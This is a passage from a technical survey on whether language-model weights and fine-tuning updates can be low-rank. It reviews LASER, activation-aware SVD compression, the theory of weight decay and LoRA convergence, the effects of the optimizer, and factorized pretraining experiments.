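In some experiments, removing weak directions helped. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER, which replaces one weight matrix with its best low-rank approximation, without further training. It tries different layers, matrix types and ranks, and keeps the change that helps most. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, cutting the rank in a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%.

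The gains came mostly from MLP matrices in late layers and were largest for facts that were rare in the training data. The same cut in early layers did harm. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak directions of a matrix, the model answered with common words such as "the" or with a wrong answer of the right kind. They suggest that these directions interfere with the correct answer, so removing them lets the model recall facts it learned only weakly.

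LASER shows that not every direction found in training is useful for every task. It doesn't show that the model as a whole is low-rank, since it changes one matrix at a time and selects the cut that works best. After the cut to an MLP input matrix, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on the Pile, the text it was trained on. The weak directions therefore helped the model predict its training text, even though they hurt its answers to these questions.

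Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Data-free Weight Compress and Denoise for Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to a whole model. They treat the weights as a low-rank signal plus noise from training, and factor related matrices together, such as the query and key matrices. With 20% of its parameters removed, LLaMA-7B kept 93.4% of its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would score about 36% on these tests, though, and the compressed model kept only about 84% of the original's lead over guessing.

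Staats and colleagues tried to reconcile LASER with a 2022 study by Hsu and colleagues, *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, which found small singular values essential. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, because Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before truncating them, while Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune at all. The BERT experiment by Staats and colleagues fits this explanation, since removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt only after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values and that pruning an aligned model could undo its alignment.

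The experiment by Staats and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion, because fine-tuning could repair the damage when they removed the directions first but not when they removed them afterward. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect this chance to recover as well as new information in the weak directions. The result also comes from one old model and one task, and they did not test alignment directly. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the weakest directions already mattered in Pythia, which had only been pretrained. Part of the conflict may come from what each study measured, since removing weak directions can improve answers to one kind of question while making general text prediction worse.

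### Low-rank activations, full-rank weights

The activations of a language model are often much closer to low-rank than its weights. Balzano and colleagues credit this finding to Yu and Wu's 2023 paper, *Compressing Transformers: Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!* High-rank weights can produce low-rank activations because the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. If the inputs to a layer lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, its outputs span at most 50 dimensions, even if the weight matrix has 4,096 equally strong directions, because the other 4,046 directions receive no input.

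*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compared attention weights with the scores they produce in five models. An attention head scores a pair of tokens x and y as xᵀMy, up to a constant, where M = W_QᵀW_K is the product of the head's query and key matrices. (Models that rotate queries and keys by position insert that rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K.) The rank of M cannot exceed the width of the head, which was 64 or 128. Lee computed the spectrum of M, then subtracted the average score in each row and computed the spectrum of the scores on five 256-token passages. The table gives the median number of directions that hold 90% of the energy.

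| Model | Width of a head | Learned matrix M | Scores on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

Lee calls the learned spectrum flat, which is an overstatement because a truly flat spectrum would need 116 of 128 directions. Still, the gap between the weights and the scores is large in every model.

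Such a gap has two possible explanations. Every text may use the same few directions of a matrix, in which case one could delete the rest permanently. Or each text may use a few directions but different texts use different ones, in which case the model needs them all. Lee favours the second explanation and concludes that no fixed low-rank projection will work. The measurements don't settle this, because Lee analysed each passage separately and did not test how well one projection would serve many passages.

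In some image models, many directions in the weight matrices seem to go unused. Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, projected each weight matrix onto the directions that its inputs and outputs occupy. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, the average rank fell from 94% of the maximum to 35%. After fine-tuning, the factored model had 48% of the original parameters, and its accuracy had fallen only from 80.9% to 80.7%. These models were trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. A network with broader pretraining used 69% of the available rank. Language models train on far more varied data, so one would expect them to use more of their directions too.

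### Compression weighted by activations

Plain SVD finds the low-rank matrix whose entries are closest to those of W. For a language model, it makes more sense to look for the one whose outputs are closest on real inputs. *Lillama* (2024) sets out this objective: run sample text through the model, record the inputs x to a layer, and choose the low-rank matrix W̃ that makes Wx − W̃x small on average. If C is the average of xxᵀ over the sample, then

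average of ‖Wx − W̃x‖² = ‖(W − W̃)C^{1/2}‖²

The Eckart–Young theorem applies to the right-hand side, so the best W̃ is the SVD of WC^{1/2}, truncated to its k largest singular values and multiplied on the right by the inverse of C^{1/2}.

A rank-1 approximation of a 2 × 2 matrix shows why the two methods can give different results. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 2 and 1, and the two coordinates vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 and 100. Plain SVD keeps the first direction because its singular value is larger, and the average squared error in the output is 1² × 100 = 100. The weighted method keeps the second direction, and the error is 2² × 1 = 4. The weighted method therefore has four times the squared error in the entries of W but only 1/25 of the average squared error in the layer's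 outputs.

The same reversal occurs in real models. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared several methods on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. One of them reproduced the entries of the weight matrices 37% more accurately than SVD-LLM, which weights errors by activations. But its error on the activations was 3.0 times as large as SVD-LLM's, and its perplexity was higher by nearly the same factor, 3.2.

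In Jaiswal and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2-7B, plain SVD had a perplexity of 91.99 at the 30% setting, while SVD-LLM had 7.98. At 50%, plain SVD gave no valid result, SVD-LLM had 16.61, and ASVD, another activation-aware method, had 14.76 when combined with WeLore's choice of rank for each matrix. Plain SVD fails at these settings partly because it keeps the wrong directions, so its failure alone doesn't prove that the model needs a high rank.

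Truncating a weight matrix removes some of its directions and also reduces its overall strength. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, measured these two effects separately in GPT-2. Truncating the attention matrices with plain SVD to an eighth of their directions made the representations of different tokens more alike, and the effective rank of those representations fell from 3.16 to 2.93 at one layer. Shrinking the value and output matrices by the same amount without truncating them lowered it only to 3.12, so about 83% of the drop came from which directions the truncation kept. The test used a small model and a handful of sentences.

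Activations do not show how much an output error matters to the rest of the model, so newer methods also estimate each error's effect on the loss. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) found that combining activations with these estimates worked better than using activations alone. Using only the estimated effect on the loss, as Hsu and colleagues did, was worse than plain SVD.

One of the strongest recent results comes from KFAC-SVD, a method of this kind. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, published in October 2026, tested it on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. When Llama-3-8B was compressed to 70% of its original size, KFAC-SVD gave 49% lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the best earlier method. Searching for a suitable compression level for each layer increased the improvement to 66%.

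Such gains are large partly because the earlier methods perform badly on recent models. *LowRankArena* (2026) compared compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B without retraining. With 60% of the model retained, SVD-LLM had a perplexity of 1,187.78 on C4, and Basis Sharing, which shares factors between layers, had 461.21. MoDeGPT, the strongest pruning method compared, had 51.82. *LACE-SVD* (2026), which corrects errors that build up from layer to layer, still lost 23.1% in average accuracy when it removed 40% of the parameters, compared with 28.9% for SVD-LLM.

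All these methods start from weights that ordinary training produced, with nothing to encourage low rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) added a penalty that concentrates the spectrum while training a 257-million-parameter language model from scratch. The average effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, and the loss on held-out text rose by only 1.10%. At least at that scale, a model can reach nearly the same loss with a much lower effective rank than ordinary training produces.

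## Does theory say that the best weights are low-rank?

No theorem shows that the best weights of a language model are low-rank, or that the best fine-tuning update is. Existing proofs of low rank either assume that something else is low-rank, usually a layer's inputs or the function to be learned, or add a penalty that favours low rank. Several also hold only for plain gradient descent, which is not how language models are trained.

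### When a layer's inputs span few directions

The simplest argument for low-rank updates uses only a projection. Take a fine-tuned model and collect the input vectors that one layer receives on the training data, one per token, as the columns of a matrix H. Suppose these vectors span k dimensions, and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto that span. P leaves the training inputs as they are, so PH = H and

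(ΔW P)H = ΔW(PH) = ΔW H

Replacing ΔW by ΔWP therefore changes none of the layer's outputs on the training data, and ΔWP has rank at most k. Later layers receive the same inputs, so we can make the replacement in every layer at once without changing the training loss. If the training data supply only 100 input vectors to a layer, any update to its 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be replaced by one of rank 100 or less with the same training loss. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version that also removes output directions with no effect on the loss.

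The same algebra works for W itself, but projecting W is riskier on new data. If an input is perpendicular to all the training inputs, a projected weight matrix outputs zero, whereas a projected update doesn't change the pretrained model's output.

In practice k is rarely small, because it depends on the number of tokens, not the number of texts. A hundred texts of 500 tokens each give 50,000 input vectors. If these span all 4,096 dimensions, P is the identity matrix and the argument gives no reduction in rank. The activations of language models are often approximately low-rank, so projecting onto their strongest directions may still change the outputs only slightly, but how much this raises the loss has to be measured.

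### Deep linear networks learn strong directions first

A second line of theory asks whether training itself prefers low rank. Balzano and colleagues note that the mathematics of this question covers almost only deep linear networks. The simplest has two layers and learns a target matrix Φ by minimizing ½‖W₂W₁ − Φ‖². Suppose both layers start very small, equal in size and aligned with the singular directions of Φ. For a direction that has strength s in Φ, let σ be its current strength in the product W₂W₁. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, it grows as

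dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer. While σ is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so strong directions become large long before weak ones. For a single matrix trained on the same loss, the equation is dσ/dt = s − σ, and every direction approaches its target at the same relative speed.

Suppose Φ has two directions, of strength 10 and 1, and the learned strength of each starts at 0.0001. At t = 1, the two-layer network has learned more than 99.9% of the strong direction and less than 0.1% of the weak one, so the product of its two matrices is almost exactly rank 1. A single matrix has learned about 63% of each direction by then. By t = 10, the two-layer network has learned both almost completely. Its training passes through low-rank matrices on the way to Φ, but ends at one only if Φ is low-rank, training is stopped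 early, or more than one matrix fits the data.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about Φ. Balzano and colleagues show that when Φ is low-rank, gradient descent changes each weight matrix only within a small fixed subspace. They find similar behaviour in nonlinear networks that classify images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where only a small portion of the singular values changed much. Both datasets have ten classes, so the corresponding Φ has ten rows and a rank of at most 10. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nobody has shown that its target is low-rank.

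The theory also requires the weights to start near zero, whereas pretraining starts from full-rank random matrices with considerable norm. LoRA comes closer to meeting this requirement because its product BA starts at zero.

### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding λ/2 times the energy of the weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the decay. When two matrices appear only as a product, the penalty favours low rank through the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, written ‖M‖_*:

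‖M‖_* = the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with BA = M

A single direction is enough to show why. If its strength σ is the product of two numbers a and b, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals σ. With a single matrix, the penalty for the same strength is σ²/2. The gradient of this quadratic penalty shrinks to zero as σ does, so the penalty never quite removes a direction. The linear penalty has a constant gradient and can reduce a weak direction to exactly zero.

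Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work this out for a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size. With enough inner dimensions, the two-factor network subtracts λ from each target strength and drops any direction weaker than λ, while a single matrix divides every strength by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Strength in the target | Learned by two factors | Learned by a single matrix |
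|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

The product has rank 3, while the single matrix still has rank 5. The single matrix has the same effective rank as the target because all its singular values shrank by the same factor.

Training favours low rank in this way only if it finds the split between A and B with the smallest weight-decay penalty. The gradients of the two factors balance the decay wherever gradient descent with weight decay stops: GAᵀ = −λB and BᵀG = −λA. Multiplying the first equation by Bᵀ on the left and the second by Aᵀ on the right makes their left sides identical, so BᵀB = AAᵀ, which is the condition for the smallest penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this holds for any differentiable loss. They also show that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training if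 the steps are tiny and the weights stay bounded, so the pressure toward low rank begins long before training converges.

In a transformer, the identity applies to the product of the query and key matrices in each head and to the product of the value and output matrices, but not to the MLP, where a nonlinear step separates the matrices. It also applies to LoRA, where weight decay on A and B acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the update.

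Low rank obtained this way is an effect of the penalty and may not suit the task. Kobayashi and colleagues found that inducing low rank in attention layers could damage language models, and that it helped to set the weight decay of those layers separately from the rest of the model.

### Theorems about fine-tuning

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, analyse fine-tuning in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime the weights move so little that the model's outputs f change almost linearly with them:

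f(W + ΔW) ≈ f(W) + ⟨∇f(W), ΔW⟩

Jang and colleagues assume that the network's outputs change approximately linearly with the weight update ΔW during fine-tuning. They rely on 2023 experiments by Malladi and colleagues, in which this held for prompt-based fine-tuning on many, but not all, language tasks. With N training examples and K outputs per example, the linearized loss depends on ΔW only through KN numbers. Jang and colleagues prove that some optimal update then has rank r, where r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

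Training could still miss this low-rank optimum by getting stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point where it can stop improving although a lower loss exists elsewhere. They show that a tiny random change to the loss removes all such points if the adapter rank r is high enough that r(r + 1)/2 exceeds KN. In their language experiments, N was 32 and K was 2, so an optimum of rank 10 or less exists and an adapter rank of 11 is enough for the guarantee. LoRA and full fine-tuning of the linearized model reached the same training loss, but LoRA took longer at lower ranks.

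The guarantee weakens quickly for text generation, where K is the size of the vocabulary. With 1,000 predicted tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, KN is 100 million and the bound on r is 14,141. If the final output matrix stays frozen, K can instead be the number of entries in the last hidden vector, here 4,096, which lowers the bound to 2,861. But with 2,049 or more tokens, even this lower bound allows a 4,096 × 4,096 update to have full rank. Jang and colleagues do not determine the minimum rank an optimal update must have.

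In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) drop the linear approximation. They assume instead that full fine-tuning with a nuclear-norm penalty has a best solution of low rank r*, which is close to assuming the answer. They also assume that the loss around this solution curves upward along low-rank directions, though not too sharply. If the adapter rank r is at least r*, then any point near the optimum where LoRA training can settle is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses all r directions and has large weights. They call the bad outcome "failing loudly" because its high rank and size make it easy to notice. In their tests, it appeared only when both LoRA matrices started from large random values, and never with the usual zero start.

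To check the assumption about r*, they fully fine-tuned the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base, an older language model of width 768, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They varied the penalty and recorded the highest rank of any update:

| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rank | 749 | 107 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the update was nearly full-rank. Its rank of 749 is the number of singular values above 0.0001 in the normalized matrix, so the update could still be approximately low-rank. A moderate penalty did not hurt test accuracy on this task, so a good low-rank solution existed even though unpenalized training did not end at one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, the penalty reduced the rank similarly but lowered accuracy significantly.

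Whether the curvature assumption holds depends on the adapter rank. Kim and colleagues estimated the relevant constant by random sampling and found 0.0061 at rank 8, 0.0002 at rank 32 and −0.0445 at rank 64. The theorem requires a positive value, so it does not cover rank 64, which is within the range people commonly use.

They also adapt an argument by Galanti and colleagues about gradient descent on small random batches. If each example in a batch of b contributes a rank-1 piece to the gradient, one step adds at most rank b. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of every earlier step, so only recent steps matter. If the weights converge, they lie within a relative error ε of a matrix with rank at most b × ln(ε/4)/ln(1 − μλ), where μ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and an error of 10%, the bound is about 123,000 even for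 a batch of one, so it does not restrict the rank of a matrix of width 4,096.

#### The bottleneck-rank theorem

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, need neither the linear approximation nor an assumed low-rank optimum. They start from the observation behind the projection argument: if the earlier layers are frozen, the training loss depends on ΔW only through ΔW·H. For a matrix with m rows, this product contains m × rank(H) independent numbers, which they call the bottleneck rank. With a nuclear-norm penalty on the update, they prove that some optimal update has a rank r satisfying

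r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m × rank(H)

The proof turns the update into part of a larger symmetric matrix and then counts its degrees of freedom:

1. Write an optimal update as UVᵀ with the cheapest split, stack U on top of V to form R, and set Z = RRᵀ. The update is the upper right block of Z. Half the trace of Z (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the update's nuclear norm.
2. Consider all matrices Z of this kind that give the same outputs on the training inputs. This condition amounts to m × rank(H) linear equations. Those with the smallest trace are at least as good as the original optimum.
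3. Choose a corner of this smallest-trace set, meaning a point that does not lie between two others. A symmetric matrix of rank r can vary in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways without gaining rank. If that number exceeded the number of equations, some variation would satisfy them all, Z could move in either direction, and it would not be a corner.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the theorem compares with the projection argument as follows:

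| Dimensions spanned by the inputs | Rank bound from projection | Rank bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 904 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,861 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,095 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 5,792 |

The theorem's bound is weaker in every row, and in the last row it exceeds the largest rank the matrix can have. It is never tighter, whatever the matrix's shape. If q is the smaller of m and rank(H), then q(q + 1)/2 is at most q², which is at most m × rank(H), so the theorem always permits rank q. The counting method helps only when the loss depends on fewer numbers than the layer's full output. For example, a linearized classifier with one output and 100 examples has an optimal update of rank 13 or less.

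Nguyen-Chi and colleagues obtain sharper bounds for attention by using projection again. Softmax's output does not change when every score in a row rises by the same amount, so a query update affects the output only through differences between keys. A value update affects it only through averages of the values. For a single head, the rank of the query update is therefore at most the smallest of three numbers: the head's width, the number of dimensions the inputs span, and the total number of tokens minus the number of texts. But a single text of 129 tokens raises the last number to 128, a common head width. With more tokens, the bound may only restate the limit set by the matrix's shape. It also does not limit the rank of all the heads' query matrices combined.

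They tested the bound on Qwen2.5-1.5B by adapting the query matrix of one head in each of two layers, on three text classification tasks. Adapter ranks below the estimated threshold gave worse training losses, while ranks at or above it nearly matched full fine-tuning. In the runs with many examples, the threshold was 128, the full width of the head. LoRA can make any change to the head's query matrix at that rank, so we would expect it to match full fine-tuning. The runs with fewer examples are a more informative test because their threshold was lower.

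The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds the low-rank optimum. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues construct losses for which LoRA has a spurious local minimum where the update is zero, no matter how high the adapter rank is.

### Which results hold under AdamW?

Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The projection argument holds under any optimizer because it compares two updates with the same training loss. It is less certain that AdamW ends at the low-rank update. When a layer's inputs stay fixed, plain gradient descent changes W only within their span, but Adam rescales each entry separately, which can move W outside that span.

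The preference for strong directions also depends on the optimizer. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared nine optimizers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from fewer than 500 linear measurements. Infinitely many other matrices fit the same measurements. Each optimizer trained two matrices until their product fit the measurements almost perfectly. At their best learning rates, gradient descent and three other optimizers in every run came closer to the true matrix than Adam and four similar methods. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a 100-fold range of learning rates.

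Singh attributes the difference to Adam's separate step size for every weight. Rotating the inner coordinates that two factors share doesn't change their product, and gradient descent produces the same sequence of products with or without the rotation. Adam's sequence can change because Adam squares individual gradient entries, which depend on the choice of coordinates. When Singh gradually replaced the separate step sizes with one shared value, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201 and the effective rank also fell.

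The same effect appears inside transformers. Singh trained two copies that differed only by such a rotation within each head, so they initially computed the same function. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. Adam also learned attention updates of higher rank. Rotation is not the whole explanation, though. Shampoo, one of the three optimizers grouped with gradient descent, did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes when one of its settings stayed fixed.

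Weight decay carries over in part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the AdamW step for a weight θ as

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ

where η is the learning rate, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When training stops, the decay balances the rescaled gradient and not the gradient itself. The two equations that forced BᵀB = AAᵀ no longer share a left side, so the exact link to the nuclear norm is lost. The tendency seems to survive in practice, since Kobayashi and colleagues measured lower-rank attention products in language models trained with this separate form of weight decay. They also found signs of it in the pretrained weights of Llama 2.

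Some recent designs weaken the effect further by normalizing queries and keys, so the scale of the query and key matrices no longer affects the output. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) shows that ordinary weight decay then changes only the overall scale of such a matrix, not the relative sizes of its singular values. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, however, a decay based on the nuclear norm sharply reduced the effective rank of the queries and keys.

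Standard weight decay also misses much of the possible reduction in rank. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, models of 124 to 500 million parameters trained with an explicit nuclear-norm penalty were easier to compress to low rank than models that reached the same validation loss with standard weight decay.

### Functions that need high rank

Some tasks have no good low-rank solution. A simple example is a layer that has to copy its input. If the inputs are spread evenly over 4,096 directions, a matrix of rank 128 can reproduce at most 128/4,096, or about 3%, of their average squared length.

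*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) proves a much stronger result for attention. The task is nearest-neighbour search, which here means returning whichever of several candidate vectors is closest to a query vector, where all the vectors have length one. A single full-rank head can do this for any number of candidates. If the product of its query and key matrices is a large multiple of the identity, each candidate's score is a large multiple of its dot product with the query. The nearest candidate has the largest dot product, so softmax gives it nearly all the weight.

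A head of rank r computes its scores from only r coordinates of each candidate, and adding more heads is a very inefficient remedy. For vectors of length d, reaching a small fixed error ε takes on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads. For errors below a constant divided by d + 1, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))

With d = 4,096 and r = 128, the exponent is 3,322, so roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ heads are required, even with only two candidates. In experiments with standard multi-layer transformers, full-rank models learned the task easily, but even replacing one full-rank head with two half-rank heads clearly worsened the results.

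Real language models still work with head widths of 64 to 128, and the theorem's assumptions help explain why. It assumes vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere, whereas real activations concentrate in far fewer directions. It also covers only a single attention layer. Amsel and colleagues show that adding a second, nonlinear layer reduces the number of heads needed to a polynomial in d when there are few candidates, though they conjecture that long contexts do require full rank. They also cite earlier work showing that a rank of about log N is enough to produce any sparse attention pattern over N tokens. The theorem applies to the weights that perform the search, so it sets no minimum rank for an update to a model that can already perform that search.

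## Can a language model be pretrained with low-rank weights?

The most direct way to test whether good weights can be low-rank is to replace each weight matrix W with a product BA, train the two factors from scratch, and compare the loss with that of a dense model, whose matrices have no rank limit. At sizes up to about a billion parameters, models whose matrices are limited to roughly a quarter of full rank can come close to the loss of dense models. The size of the gap depends on which quantities the comparison holds equal and on how well each model was trained.

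### Equal tokens, equal compute or equal size

Replacing an m × n matrix with factors of rank r changes both the number of parameters and the number of multiplications per input from mn to r(m + n). For a square matrix of width d, a rank of d/4 halves both. The MLP matrices in LLaMA-style models are about 8/3 times as long as they are wide, so the same rank leaves 34% of their parameters. Across all seven matrices in a layer, it leaves 40%, and factoring reduces the total whenever r is below about 0.63d.

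A factorized copy of a dense model is therefore smaller and takes less compute to train on each token. Researchers can compare the two models by training both on the same tokens, by giving the factorized model more tokens until the training compute is equal, or by making the factorized model wider or deeper until both are the same size.

An early scaling study shows how much this choice matters. Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Low-Rank Training in Transformer Language Models*, trained models of 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They factorized only the MLP matrices and left the first layer's MLP dense, because factorizing it hurt performance significantly. Three pairs of their models give three different results:

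| Held equal | Dense model | Perplexity | Factorized model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,274M parameters, 25.5B tokens | 12.46 | 744M parameters, 25.5B tokens | 13.55 |
| Size (nearly) | 729M parameters, 14.6B tokens | 14.29 | 744M parameters, 25.5B tokens | 13.55 |
| Compute | 729M parameters, 14.6B tokens | 14.29 | 464M parameters, 22.3B tokens | 14.27 |

The same 744-million-parameter model performs worse than the dense model in the first comparison and better in the second, where it used 1.8 times as much compute. At equal compute, the factorized and dense models perform equally well. The factorized model in that row also has narrower attention and a wider MLP, so low rank is not the only difference.

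When factorized and dense models were trained on the same number of tokens, the perplexity gap between them shrank as the models grew. With the rank at a quarter of the model's width, the factorized model's perplexity was 12.5% above the dense model's at 110 million parameters and 8.7% above it at 1.3 billion. At half the width, the gap fell from 4.6% to 3.2%. Wei and colleagues concluded that factorized models have steeper scaling curves, but results from four sizes are weak evidence about much larger models.

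*Scalable Efficient Training of Large Language Models with Low-dimensional Projected Attention* factorized only the attention layers and found that this improved both quality and efficiency. This is consistent with the spectra of ordinary pretrained models, in which the query and key matrices are the closest to low-rank.

### Early failures came from training, not rank

For some time, the most widely copied result on fully factorized models was very poor. It came from the 2024 GaLore paper, whose own method leaves the weights full-rank. The paper trained LLaMA-style models on equal numbers of tokens from C4. Plain factorization reached a perplexity of 37.41 at 350 million parameters and 142.53 at 1 billion, compared with 15.56 for the dense model at 1 billion. *SLTrain* (2024) reused these figures, and *Taming Momentum* repeated them as late as February 2026.

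The limit on rank probably doesn't explain this result. The 1-billion-parameter model had twice the rank of the 350-million-parameter one and saw twice as much text, yet its perplexity was almost four times as high. *LOST* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also tested LORO, which trains the same kind of factors with an optimizer designed for low-rank matrices. With the same number of parameters and tokens as the failed model, LORO reached a perplexity of 15.53. Weights of that rank could therefore do about as well as the dense baseline, but the earlier training run did not reach them.

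Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) benchmarked many methods in *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* and reached a similar conclusion. Plain factorization worked, with a moderate loss of quality. Periodically refactorizing the weights and resetting the optimizer's momentum improved the results enough to give lower perplexity than GaLore at 1 billion parameters. But dense training still gave the best results once they had chosen its optimizer and settings properly. When a low-rank model beats a dense baseline copied from earlier work, the baseline may therefore have been poorly tuned.

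### Why factorized training is unstable

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, trace the instability to the way changes in the two factors combine. If one training step changes B by δB and A by δA, the product changes by

δW = δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

When W is the product of two factors, B and A, the effect on W of changing one factor depends on the size of the other. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves W the same, but the same change in A then changes W ten times as much. AdamW sets the steps for A and B separately, so nothing limits the size of δW, the resulting change in W. In one attention output matrix, Janson and colleagues found that the spectral norm of δW (its largest singular value) was 10 to 30 times as high in factorized training as in dense training. Large changes to W cause large changes in the layer's outputs, which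 can make training diverge.

Their optimizer, Spectron, limits the spectral norm of δW to the learning rate η. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates a running average of the gradient for each factor.
2. It orthogonalizes each average, which means setting all its singular values to about 1 while keeping its singular directions. An existing optimizer, Muon, does the same.
3. It estimates the largest singular values of the current factors, σ_A and σ_B.
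4. It moves each factor by its orthogonalized average times ρ = η/(σ_A + σ_B + 1).

The three terms of δW then have spectral norms of at most ρσ_A, ρσ_B and ρ². If ρ is below 1, these bounds add up to no more than ρ(σ_A + σ_B + 1), which equals η. For example, if η = 0.01, σ_A = 4 and σ_B = 5, then ρ is 0.001 and the change in W has a spectral norm of at most 0.009001.

Janson and colleagues factorized every matrix except the embeddings, which convert between tokens and vectors. They trained each factorized model on more tokens than its dense counterpart so that both used the same compute. The table compares Spectron with plain AdamW and with self-guided training, an earlier method that trains a dense copy of each matrix alongside the factors and gradually phases it out.

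| Factorized model | Dense counterpart | Tokens: factorized / dense | Perplexity: AdamW | Self-guided | Spectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94M | 134M | 2.7B / 1.9B | 26.43 | 24.17 | 21.86 |
| 297M | 500M | 10.0B / 5.9B | 15.54 | 15.53 | 14.62 |
| 454M | 780M | 15.6B / 9.1B | 14.57 | 13.70 | 12.11 |

The smallest Spectron model had a loss of 3.084, compared with 3.070 for its dense counterpart. The largest matched the loss of the 780-million-parameter dense model with 42% fewer parameters.

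Most of the improvement came from orthogonalization. In a separate test on the 94-million-parameter model, plain gradient descent gave a perplexity of 1,042. Orthogonalization alone reduced this to 20.95, and adding the adjustment for the size of the factors reduced it to 20.26.

#### How much does the match with dense models show?

The equal-compute result does not isolate the effect of low rank, because the dense baseline was probably too large for its training budget. It was trained on about 12 tokens per parameter, while Wei and colleagues followed a scaling law and trained their dense models on 20. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a dense model of about 595 million parameters. The 780-million-parameter baseline is larger than that by a factor of 1.31, and a 454-million-parameter model would be smaller by the same factor. A dense model of 454 million parameters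 trained on 15.6 billion tokens might therefore have matched the baseline too, but Janson and colleagues do not report such a run.

They report that factorized models beat dense models of similar size, but those comparisons do not control for compute. Based on the training lengths they list, the 454-million-parameter factorized model used 2.4 times as much compute as the 500-million-parameter dense one.

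The weights are also less low-rank than the name suggests. Each matrix's rank is a quarter of its input width, which is large for the down matrix because its input comes from the wide middle of the MLP. The published parameter counts imply that the down matrices of the 454-million-parameter model have rank 1,024 out of a possible 1,536. Their factors have 92% as many parameters as the full matrices would.

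Lower ranks did much worse. For the 94-million-parameter model, cutting the rank from a quarter to an eighth of the input width raised perplexity from 20.26 to 42.65. At ranks of 0.4 and 0.5 of the input width, the loss fell to 3.028 and 3.013, below the dense model's 3.070. However, setting the rank by input width means the down matrices are no longer low-rank at these two settings, and at 0.5, factoring a square matrix saves no parameters.

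With equal compute, the 454-million-parameter low-rank model took 19% longer to train than its dense counterpart. Each step took about 31% less time, but the model needed 72% more steps. Janson and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to less optimized code for multiplying by two factor matrices.

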